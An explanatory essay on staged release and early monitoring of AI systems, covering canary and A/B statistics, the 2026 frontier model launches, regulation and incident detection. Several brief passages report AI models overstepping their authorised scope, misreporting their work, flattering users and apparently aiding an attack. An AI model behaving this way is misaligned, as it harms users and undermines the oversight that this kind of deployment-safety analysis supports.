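A developer can protect outsiders during training and tests by keeping a model off the internet. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI cut off internet access for its most capable systems before it resumed training them. But the developer can't learn how an isolated model behaves with real users, and has to give them access at some point. Staged release limits how many people are exposed to the model's faults at each step.

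Releasing a system in stages makes sense if launches are especially dangerous. It also makes sense if every change is, because updates can go through the same stages. But it does little about drift or complacency, which may become serious only after the last stage.

### Five kinds of stage

Take a customer-service assistant that handles 500,000 conversations a day, and suppose its developer wants to replace the model behind it.

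The developer could begin with shadow running, in which the new model receives copies of real messages but customers see only the old model's answers. This tests the new model on questions that testers never thought of, without its wrong answers reaching customers. However, a customer's second message responds to what the old model said, so the trial can't test how the new model handles a full conversation. Agents are harder to run this way. If a shadow agent could issue refunds, some customers would be refunded twice, so the developer has to give it simulated tools, which makes the trial less realistic.

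In a canary release, the new model answers a small share of customers, say 5%. Those customers react to its answers, and any refunds it issues are real. Google gives the example of a new version that would fail 20% of requests if released to everyone. A 5% canary keeps the overall error rate at 1%. That makes the fault hard to see in the total, so engineers need to compare error rates for each version.

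The old version has to run alongside the new one as a control. If the developer replaced it completely and compared complaints from one week to the next, a rise could be due to a holiday or a billing error. Google also advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results. A canary can be very short if the developer is checking only for technical problems. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automatic check that needs at least five minutes of data. It tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, so it will miss a fault that both versions share.

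An A/B test compares how customers behave with the old and new models. The developer assigns each customer to one model at random and usually keeps them on it for days or weeks. This can show whether customers come back, ask for a human more often or stop checking what the assistant tells them. A canary that divides traffic by request can't measure these effects well, because one customer may get both versions in the same afternoon. The result of an A/B test depends on what the developer measures. For example, OpenAI's test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update favoured a model that flattered people.

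A phased rollout then raises the share of traffic, perhaps to 10%, 50% and finally 100%. The additional traffic exposes rarer failures and problems caused by the volume itself. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so they can go unnoticed if the release happens in a quiet hour.

With access by user group, the developer chooses who gets the system instead of drawing users at random. Staff might come first, then invited testers, selected companies, paying customers and everyone else. This can come before any of the other stages. It lets specialists spend weeks on difficult work with their own data and explain what went wrong. A security firm may quickly learn how well a model breaks into networks, which a random 5% of shoppers would probably never try. But the chosen users differ from everyone else, so the developer has no fair control group.

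### How long a stage must last

By the rule of three, a stage with $u$ uses a day and no failures can rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more, with 95% confidence, after

$$d = \frac{3}{p\,u}\ \text{days}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Uses per day in the stage | Clean uses needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 500,000 conversations | 300,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 conversations | 300,000 | 12 days |
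| 1 in a million | 500,000 conversations | 3 million | 6 days |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 agent tasks | 3 million | 150 days |

The 14 hours in the first row applies only when everyone is using the new model, which then handles 500,000 conversations a day. A 5% canary, in the second row, needs 12 days to handle the same number of conversations as the first row. The last row is the most worrying, because agents can do more damage per task than chatbots can per conversation, and they perform fewer tasks than chatbots have conversations.

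These times also assume that somebody recognises every failure. If only one in ten is recognised, the canary has to run for 120 days. The stage can continue after one failure, but the developer then needs about 474,000 uses instead of 300,000 for the same bound. If engineers change the model in response to the failure, they should restart the count, because the earlier uses involved a different version.

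Repeated uses by the same person also provide less evidence than the formula implies. If 50 enthusiasts hold most of the conversations, we learn much more about their habits than about the public's from 300,000 conversations without an incident.

For faults that are already common, the developer wants to know whether the new version makes them more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

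$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

uses. A rise in bad answers from 1% to 1.2% requires about 43,000 conversations in each group, which the assistant could collect within two days. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 requires about 2.4 million in each. Stages of ordinary length can therefore catch a modest increase in a common fault, but they can miss a doubling of a rare one.

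A stage with no observed failures can also mislead if the model behaves differently in other settings. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the card's change log, a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI made staged release well known among AI developers in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. It worried that people would use the model for spam and false news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse by then. Two computer scientists had already published their own copy of the full model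 in August, which limited how much further delay could achieve.

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of the GPT-2 release, because anyone could download the weights and keep them. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. Hosting the model allowed OpenAI to cut off a user or withdraw the model.

Restricted releases became common again in 2026 as models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes a programme that OpenAI launched in February for approved security professionals and later expanded with more tiers. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security group that includes Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to FoxxeLabs'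 *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Challenge Anthropic's Gated Approach*. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) restricted a small security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners.

OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra separately from access to its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that security customers were among the first to get access. Only a group of testers could initially use the model for the most advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

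Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. According to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave the model to only some of the more than 650 partners in its Fairwind security programme. It opened the model to developers, companies and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, was also limited to selected users for 13 days.

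| Model | First release | Wider release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019, smallest version only | November 2019, full version | About 9 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | Paying users and developers | Planned as a matter of days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, some Fairwind partners | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, selected security defenders | 10 November 2026 | 13 days |

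On 28 September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The decision applied only to Astra. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* notes that OpenAI did upgrade the cheaper Sol model to version 6.1.

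Fifty days after that report, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to several groups of subscribers and to outside developers on the same day. Webtekno mentions feedback from early testers, so some people outside the company had probably used Astra before the release. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models reached OpenAI's "Critical" risk level for cybersecurity, and that Astra was OpenAI's first public model at the "High" level for speeding up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

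By December 2026, Argon, Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra were all available to paying customers. A system described as "widely available" can still be restricted. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Carbon was open only to customers on Google's most expensive consumer plans and to developers who pay for access.

### Finding faults and limiting misuse

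Most of the restrictions in 2026 were at least partly meant to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. To limit misuse, a developer wants users it can trust, though people who resemble the eventual public, including careless ones, are better for finding faults. Argon's first users had to log in with methods that resist password theft, control which employees had access, and keep records of use, and they couldn't share or resell the model.

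A quiet period with such users is weak evidence that the model is safe from misuse, because the developer has excluded the people most likely to misuse it. Releasing the model to them can still reveal accidental faults. If the partners ran 20,000 agent tasks a day for 13 days without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 87,000 for their kind of work. That limit would be useful, but not very reassuring for an agent that will soon perform millions of tasks for other people.

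The two kinds of stage should also end for different reasons. A fault-finding stage can end after enough use without faults. A restriction against misuse should last until either safeguards can stop attackers or defenders have fixed the flaws the model can find. For some abilities, neither may ever happen. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access as a head start for organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports Google's claim that Carbon quickly helped its first users find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. But a hospital that learned of such a flaw on the tenth day would have had only three days to fix it before the model's wider release.

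*Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google wanted to use Carbon's limited release both to gather feedback and to improve its guardrails before opening access further. Combining these purposes saves time, but a developer could mistake praise from security experts for evidence that the model is ready for the public.

### Whether staging reduces harm

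The basic argument is arithmetic. If a change reaches a share $s$ of a service with $N$ uses an hour, causes harm at the rate $r$ and stays in place for $T$ hours, the number of harmful events is

$$H = s \times N \times r \times T$$

If $T$ stays the same, a 1% stage prevents 99% of the harm from a fault that the developer catches during that stage. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million computers it affected, and had taken as long to react, about 85,000 would have crashed. This estimate is reasonable in this case because a crashed computer is easy to notice.

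For less obvious faults, $T$ may grow as $s$ shrinks. Suppose the customer-service assistant gives harmful advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, one harmed customer in ten complains, and the developer reacts after 50 complaints. A full release would harm 500 customers a day, so the developer would react after one day. A 5% canary would harm 25 customers a day, so the developer would react after 20 days. Either way, 500 customers would be harmed before the developer reacted. The canary would reduce harm only while engineers were fixing the problem. If the fix took another day, the total would be 525 with the canary and 1,000 with the full release.

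A staged release limits harm most when the developer compares the new version with the old one instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 initially affected a smaller share of requests than many canary releases do, but nobody was comparing those requests with the rest, and the fault lasted for weeks.

The direct evidence for staged releases is weaker than the arithmetic. Google demonstrates the benefit of a canary with an artificial web service that its engineers programmed to fail. Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's automatic system evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, so a company with a great deal of data evidently finds the practice worthwhile. That figure doesn't show how many incidents the checks prevented, and the checks mostly cover technical failures.

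OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of an AI developer stopping before a public release, and it shows why a new version needs its own checks. OpenAI had tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Less than four weeks after publishing that result, OpenAI held back version 6.1 for problems with the same kind of behaviour. Version 6.1 wasn't necessarily worse than version 6, since OpenAI may have raised its standard. Nobody can measure the harm that the decision prevented, because the public never used version 6.1.

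A convincing study would randomly assign many comparable updates to staged or immediate release and count the harmful events that occurred before each fault was fixed. Companies might reasonably refuse to release some updates to everyone at once, but they could still compare short stages with long ones.

### Objections to relying on stages

Early users can differ so much from the public that a stage without failures is only weak evidence that a full launch will be safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with people in a medical crisis. If these make up 0.1% of conversations among invited testers and 5% among the public, the failure rate is 1 in a million for the testers and 1 in 20,000 for the public, which is 50 times as high. A stage of 300,000 conversations with the testers would have a 74% chance of showing no failure. Randomly choosing which existing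 customers get the system first makes the early users representative of those customers, but not of people who will arrive only after a full launch, so developers also need to recruit the users they expect to be most at risk.

The stage may also measure the wrong thing. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's internal tests. Yet Franzen reports that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. A developer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these measures it checked.

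Adding measures helps up to a point, and Google suggests no more than a dozen for a canary. With 12 independent measures that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, and engineers who see false alarms that often will start to ignore the alerts. Reading a random sample of conversations is a better way to look for problems nobody thought to measure. If reviewers read 300 and find nothing wrong, the rate of visible faults is probably below 1%. A sample of that size might have exposed a model that flattered everyone, though it won't reveal rare dangers.

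Some harms take longer to appear than any practical stage lasts. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may build up over months, and an employee's skills may decline over years. The developer can keep a small random group of users on the old version for that long and compare outcomes. But it would have to keep paying to run the old model, and that group would miss safety improvements. If the old version has a known serious fault, keeping people on it would be hard to defend.

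Competition pressures companies to keep stages short. Google announced Carbon 28 days after Argon, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day Google widened access to Carbon. At that pace, several generations of models would come out during a 150-day stage for an agent. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without its safety documentation, Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who said companies were releasing models too quickly to compete with each other.

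Developers sometimes resist this pressure. OpenAI gave up a planned release in September 2026 while its rivals were launching models. Frequent releases can also be safer if each one is small, because engineers then have fewer possible causes to investigate and less to undo. This applies better to a changed prompt or tool than to a newly trained model, in which almost any behaviour may have changed. For new models, developers would probably need to share a minimum waiting period, since a company that waits alone loses customers.

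Staged release is hardest with open weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't roll it back or keep it from a particular group, and others can remove its safeguards by training it further. A developer can still offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, but it then has to find any faults before publication. Releasing GPT-2 in stages, by model size, allowed time for research, but the independent copy showed that a developer controls the timing only while others can't build the same thing.

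### Rules that reopen a review after a change

Legal rules can require a new check even when competition discourages one. They differ in which changes trigger the check and whether anyone must approve the result.

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The provider can often do this check against the Act's requirements itself. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, a hiring tool needs another assessment if its provider starts selling it for decisions about dismissals. Retraining within limits that the provider specified in advance doesn't count as a substantial modification.

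These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning an old system even when a redesign would make it safer.

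A medical device maker normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another application.

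For example, the maker of a tool that detects tumours might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release an update only if the tool still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. This lets improvements reach patients sooner, but the agency has to rely on a test chosen before the update existed. An update could pass it and still miss more tumours in a group of patients that the test set barely includes, so the plan needs separate minimum results for the groups that matter.

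California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models that take more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't require official approval or a staged release, so a developer can release a model to all its customers at once if it publishes the report by then.

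California regulates driverless cars much more strictly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company also needs approval for certain later changes, such as expanding its operating area. The department can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise's after the October 2023 collision.

In 2025, the department proposed requiring 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance. A car would have to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to rule out a rate as high as the human one. The proposed minimum could reveal that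 a car often brakes for no reason or blocks traffic, but a company could meet it with a car that injures people more often than human drivers do.

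## Monitoring a system in its first weeks

A minimum mileage or a long canary release is useful only if someone notices the faults that appear during it. Large software companies have automated much of the detection of ordinary failures, such as crashes and slow replies. An AI system's bad answers and harmful actions are harder to detect automatically because monitoring software often can't distinguish them from normal operation.

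### Automatic checks at Meta

KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe a system that every code or configuration change at the company must pass on its way into use. It covers thousands of services, including those that run machine-learning models. Each check has three parts:

- A metric query retrieves a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail. An engineer writes it once, and the system fills in which machines have the change and which don't.
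- A threshold turns the measurement into a pass or a fail.
- A phase rule sets the stages of the rollout at which the check applies.

Suppose an update goes to 1% of a service's machines first. After a set observation time, the system compares the share of failed requests on those machines with that of a control group of unchanged machines. If the difference is small enough, the update moves on to more machines and the process repeats. If it is too large, most of Meta's pipelines automatically restore the old version on the updated machines, while some pause the rollout and alert the engineer on call.

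The control group makes the check much more sensitive. Suppose a service normally fails 0.2% of requests and the check uses a fixed limit of 1%. An update could quadruple the failures to 0.8% and still pass. On a busy evening, failures might rise to 1.1% on every machine, and a harmless update would fail the check. Comparing the updated machines with unchanged ones would reveal the increase in the first case, and would pass the update in the second because the busy evening affects both groups.

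The phase rule prevents checks from running on too little data. At a failure rate of 0.2%, 500 requests contain one failure on average, so two more by chance would make the rate appear to triple. Engineers also have to decide in advance how a check should treat missing data. If an update makes machines crash and stop sending measurements, there are no errors to count, and a check that only counts errors would pass.

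Choosing how long to observe a change is a compromise. Crashes show up at once, but KL and colleagues note that some faults become visible only after hours of traffic, and a longer wait delays the other updates in the queue. After its Claude Code problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised "soak periods" for any change that might make the model less intelligent, during which the change stays in limited use for a while.

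### Why engineers ignore noisy checks

False alarms are the main drawback of such checks, according to KL and colleagues. If bad updates are rare, even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 updates are bad, and that a check catches 90% of these but also fails 5% of the good ones. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. An engineer who investigates a few of these alarms will probably conclude that the next one is false too.

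At Meta, engineers stopped investigating checks that fired too often, and some wanted to delete them. Davidovič and Beyer report that people at Google have overridden a failed canary check and released a broken version. Google's system also learns what is normal for each service, so someone who keeps retrying a dangerous update can eventually get it through.

Meta began to measure the quality of each check by comparing its results every day with what happened next. For example, if engineers retried the same update after a rollback and it caused no trouble, the alarm had probably been false. Engineers could also test a revised check on the previous 30 days of data to see which past faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

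Over one year, the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. To validate the figure, two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failed checks and found the rate was about 0.5% too low. If that means percentage points, about 16 of the 500 were false alarms, rather than the 13 or 14 that a 2.7% rate implies. Because the engineers sampled failed checks, the rate is probably the share of failures that were false alarms, not the share of good updates that failed.

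KL and colleagues don't give a matching figure for real faults the checks missed. Loosening a threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faults through, so the fall from 12.1% to 2.7% doesn't by itself show that the checks improved. They do say the system prevents a significant number of serious incidents each year.

Google has a little more evidence of benefit. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that its canary checks have prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem, and report that groups without the checks have a noticeably higher rate of postmortems. But they are engineers assessing their own system, and teams that skip canary checks may be less careful in other ways. Google considered letting some failed updates through to measure the checks' effect, but decided that outages vary too much in size to give a clear answer.

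New services get the least specific checks. Meta gives each one a default set that covers things like memory use and crashes, and most owners never change it. Checks also go out of date as the service changes, so a team that tuned them for the launch can't rely on them a year later.

### Failures that raise no alarm

These methods don't transfer easily to AI behaviour. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and a tribunal later held the company liable. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that nothing in the system compared the chatbot's claims with the policy. A monitor that counts failed requests would have recorded this answer as a success.

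Chen and colleagues found that people detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Automatic monitors detected the rest. For generative AI, 11.0% of the monitors' alarms were false, compared with 3.8% for the other services. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned invalid output without reporting an error.

The gap between 38.3% and 13.7% may be partly due to the generative AI services being new, since many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other products. Generative AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in the other services. Better monitors should therefore narrow the gap, but they probably won't close it, because the failures that are hardest to detect are also the most specific to AI.

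Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent failures, which triggered no alert.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Integration, such as an outdated search index | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Evaluation, such as a test that doesn't match real use | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
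| Change in the model's behaviour that its customers didn't make | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Infrastructure, such as exhausted memory | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |

The contrast between infrastructure and the other types fits Microsoft's experience, but the 53% is a weak estimate. The incidents come from court documents, regulators, company postmortems and the press, so most were serious. The silent share is biased upward because failures that monitors catch within minutes rarely end up in court, and downward because failures that nobody discovered are missing.

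The result also depends on Bajaj's definitions, which count every evaluation failure as silent. Without those failures, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second annotator checked the type of failure for 20 incidents, but not whether they were silent. The sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which wasn't an AI system. Another 14 incidents in the collection are composites that Bajaj made up to illustrate certain types, and they are rightly excluded from the 53%.

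### Signals of bad behaviour

Developers have several ways to detect bad behaviour without an error code. The delays in this table are rough.

| Signal | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled conversations graded by a model | Hours | Faults rarer than the grader's own mistakes |
| User complaints | Days to weeks | Harm that users don't notice, or answers they like |
| Expert review | Days to weeks | Rare faults, because experts can read so little |
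| Logs of agent actions | Seconds, if software checks them | Permitted actions that are wrong in context |
| Replay of past requests | None, because it comes before release | New users and long tasks |

A model can grade far more answers than people can read, but its false alarms make rare faults hard to notice. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 answers is dangerous, and the grader flags 90% of these and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 9 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. If an update doubles the number of dangerous answers, the total flagged rises only from about 1,009 to 1,018, which is well within chance variation. People would have to read the flagged answers to notice the change.

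Grading answers one at a time can also miss a change in the answers as a whole. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. Test questions with known answers avoid some of the grader's mistakes. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on the live system, because a test on a separate machine can't detect a routing fault like the one in August of that year.

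User complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But they were slow to expose the faults in Anthropic's systems in August 2025, partly because the company had no clear way to connect them with particular changes. Recording the model version, server and settings behind each complaint would help, because comparing complaints across servers reveals a fault limited to one group of servers even when the overall complaint rate has barely changed. Such records wouldn't help detect flattery, because users may enjoy it and not complain.

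Experts can sense a problem before anyone has defined a test for it, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. But an expert who reads 60 conversations a day covers only 600 in ten working days, so experts are more useful for reading flagged or high-risk conversations than for estimating how common a rare fault is.

Logs can capture every tool call an agent makes, and software can block some actions immediately. But a log entry shows that the agent deleted a file, not whether the user wanted it deleted. A series of acceptable steps can also add up to something unacceptable, as OpenAI found when it withdrew its long-running model from staff. Someone also has to review the logs. OpenAI did not discover its agents' probable role in the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

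*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes replay, a method OpenAI uses before it releases a model. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. Ordinary tests are often unrepresentative and easy for a model to recognise as tests, and these problems should be smaller with real conversations. OpenAI searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of failure and counts the known ones to predict how often they will occur. After the release, it can take the same measurements on real traffic.

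The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any real usage data. According to The Decoder, the method held up. This is better evidence than most monitoring methods have, although OpenAI ran the test itself.

Like shadow running, replay can't test a full conversation with the new model, and regenerating one response reveals little about how an agent behaves over several hours. Replayed conversations also come from past users, and a launch may attract different ones. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and warned that older conversations might not bring out the failures that current users encounter.

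Another limit is that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to the website gmagazine. That is plausible, because if OpenAI used a quarter of the 1.3 million conversations for each model, such behaviour would turn up only once or twice per model.

### Repeated looks at the data

A team that watches a new version closely will probably check the figures every day, or even every hour, which raises the number of false alarms. A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team looks once, at a time it chose in advance. If the team looks daily and stops as soon as the result is significant, random variation on any one day can trigger a false alarm, so the overall chance is higher than 5%.

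For two versions that are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm grows like this when the looks are evenly spaced and each uses all the data so far:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would for independent tests, because today's total includes yesterday's data. But it keeps growing, so a team that never stops checking will eventually get a false alarm.

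One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at every look. Suppose a grader checks $n$ conversations with each version and finds shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ of bad answers with the new and old versions. With $\bar{p}$ as the average of the two shares, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\sqrt{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

If a team looks at the data once, the result is significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A team that plans ten looks can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by using 2.56 instead, under a correction that Stuart Pocock published in 1977.

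Suppose the team grades 5,000 conversations a day with each version. After three days, it has found 190 bad answers with the new version and 150 with the old one. This gives $z \approx 2.2$, which would be significant if the team checked only once, but not if it checks ten times, so the team continues. After five days, the counts are 320 and 250, and $z \approx 2.9$, so the team now has good reason to roll back. Correcting for repeated checks means the team needs up to about 30% more conversations to have the same chance of detecting a real difference.

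Pocock's limit works only if the team sticks to the planned number of looks at the data. If the team doesn't know how long it will monitor the system, it needs a method that stays valid indefinitely, such as the betting method that Li and colleagues use for unknown failures. A team that tracks a dozen measures also has to correct for the number of measures.

After a serious incident, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, the team should restrict the system immediately instead of waiting for a statistically significant difference. Statistical limits are for common, less serious faults, where a hasty rollback can do more harm than another day of observation.

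### Who watches, and what they need

There is less evidence about how to organise the people who watch a new system. Most of the advice comes from customary practice in cybersecurity and other industries, with support from individual accidents.

*Deployment Corrections* recommends that a developer put one team clearly in charge, perhaps the security operations centre that already watches for attacks. An incident-response plan should list the members of the response team, the decisions each can make, and the events that trigger a response. It should also cover what happens if the top decision-makers can't be reached. Staff should practise using the plan, including for problems that nobody has identified yet.

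The plan also has to specify who can stop the system. *Deployment Corrections* describes the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line, and suggests automatic action where people would be too slow. Short of withdrawing the model entirely, the developer can block certain users, limit how often people use it, turn off a feature or ban a risky use. Customers who depend on the model for safety need a fallback, such as an older model or human staff. These recommendations are reasonable, but they date from 2023, and the paper doesn't test whether developers that follow them respond faster.

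Microsoft's records offer some indirect support for clear ownership. Chen and colleagues found that about 9% of the incidents detected by monitors had to be reassigned to another team, compared with 14% of those detected by people. Monitors usually name the affected service in the alert, while a user's complaint can be about almost anything. Incidents in generative AI systems are more often detected through complaints, so someone needs to be responsible for sending each complaint to the right team.

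Monitoring a system at night and on weekends is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A smaller team can instead release updates on a weekday morning, when the people who built them are at work. The July 2025 Grok update went live late at night, and OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Friday.

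The people watching the system also need a written record of what has changed, what the tests didn't cover, which faults the developer already knows about, what normal figures look like, and how to undo the change. At Texas City, the day crew had to continue a half-finished start-up from a one-line log entry. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, although familiar problems are more likely to have guides and may be easier to resolve anyway. A new system has few familiar problems, so its guide needs updating after every incident in the first weeks.

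The team should rehearse a rollback before the launch and measure how long it takes. If a fault causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the system handles 500,000 a day, a 24-hour rollback like OpenAI's for GPT-4o allows another 500 harmful conversations, while a 30-minute rollback allows about ten. A rehearsal can also reveal that a rollback would make things worse, as one did at Knight Capital. For an agent, the rehearsal should cover the memory and tools as well as the model, and the team has to plan separately for emails, payments and other actions that a rollback can't undo.

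### When to end the closer watch

Watching a new system closely for a fixed period, such as 30 days, makes staffing easy to plan, but the period covers far more use of some systems than others. In 30 days, the busy customer-service assistant has 15 million conversations, while a specialised tool with 1,000 uses a day has 30,000.

An exit rule can instead specify how much use must pass without a serious failure. If the team wants to rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, and its monitoring catches a share $q$ of failures, it needs about

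$$n = \frac{3}{p\,q}$$

uses without a detected failure. The team can estimate $q$ by planting known errors among the conversations it reviews. This also keeps a check on complacency among the reviewers. If they find 10 of 40 planted errors, $q$ is about 25%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the team then needs 1.2 million uses.

The busy assistant reaches that number in less than three days, but many complaints won't have arrived by then. The team should count only uses old enough for a complaint to have come in. If most complaints arrive within two weeks, monitoring lasts at least 16 days, even when the number of uses determines when it ends.

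The specialised tool would need more than three years to reach 1.2 million uses. Its developer could improve the monitoring, accept a weaker limit on the failure rate, or extend the period of closer monitoring. If reviewers caught every failure, 90 days of use without one would put the failure rate below 1 in 30,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a failure could do. A hospital might reasonably decide to monitor a tool for drug doses this closely for as long as it is in use.

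As with a release stage, the total should include enough use by the people most at risk, and the count restarts after a relevant change. The team should also resume close monitoring when the system gets new users or wider permissions. Some routine sampling has to continue after close monitoring ends, because drift and complacency may only appear later.

The argument for this kind of exit rule rests on arithmetic, not on comparisons of developers that used different rules, and the choice of $p$ is a judgement about acceptable harm. Under such a rule, the developer at least has to state that judgement before the launch, when it is harder to adjust the rule to suit a tired team or an expensive rota.

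### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some monitoring of high-risk systems compulsory, though the EU has postponed these duties. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents. The Act doesn't require closer monitoring in the first weeks, so the provider has to include it in the plan.

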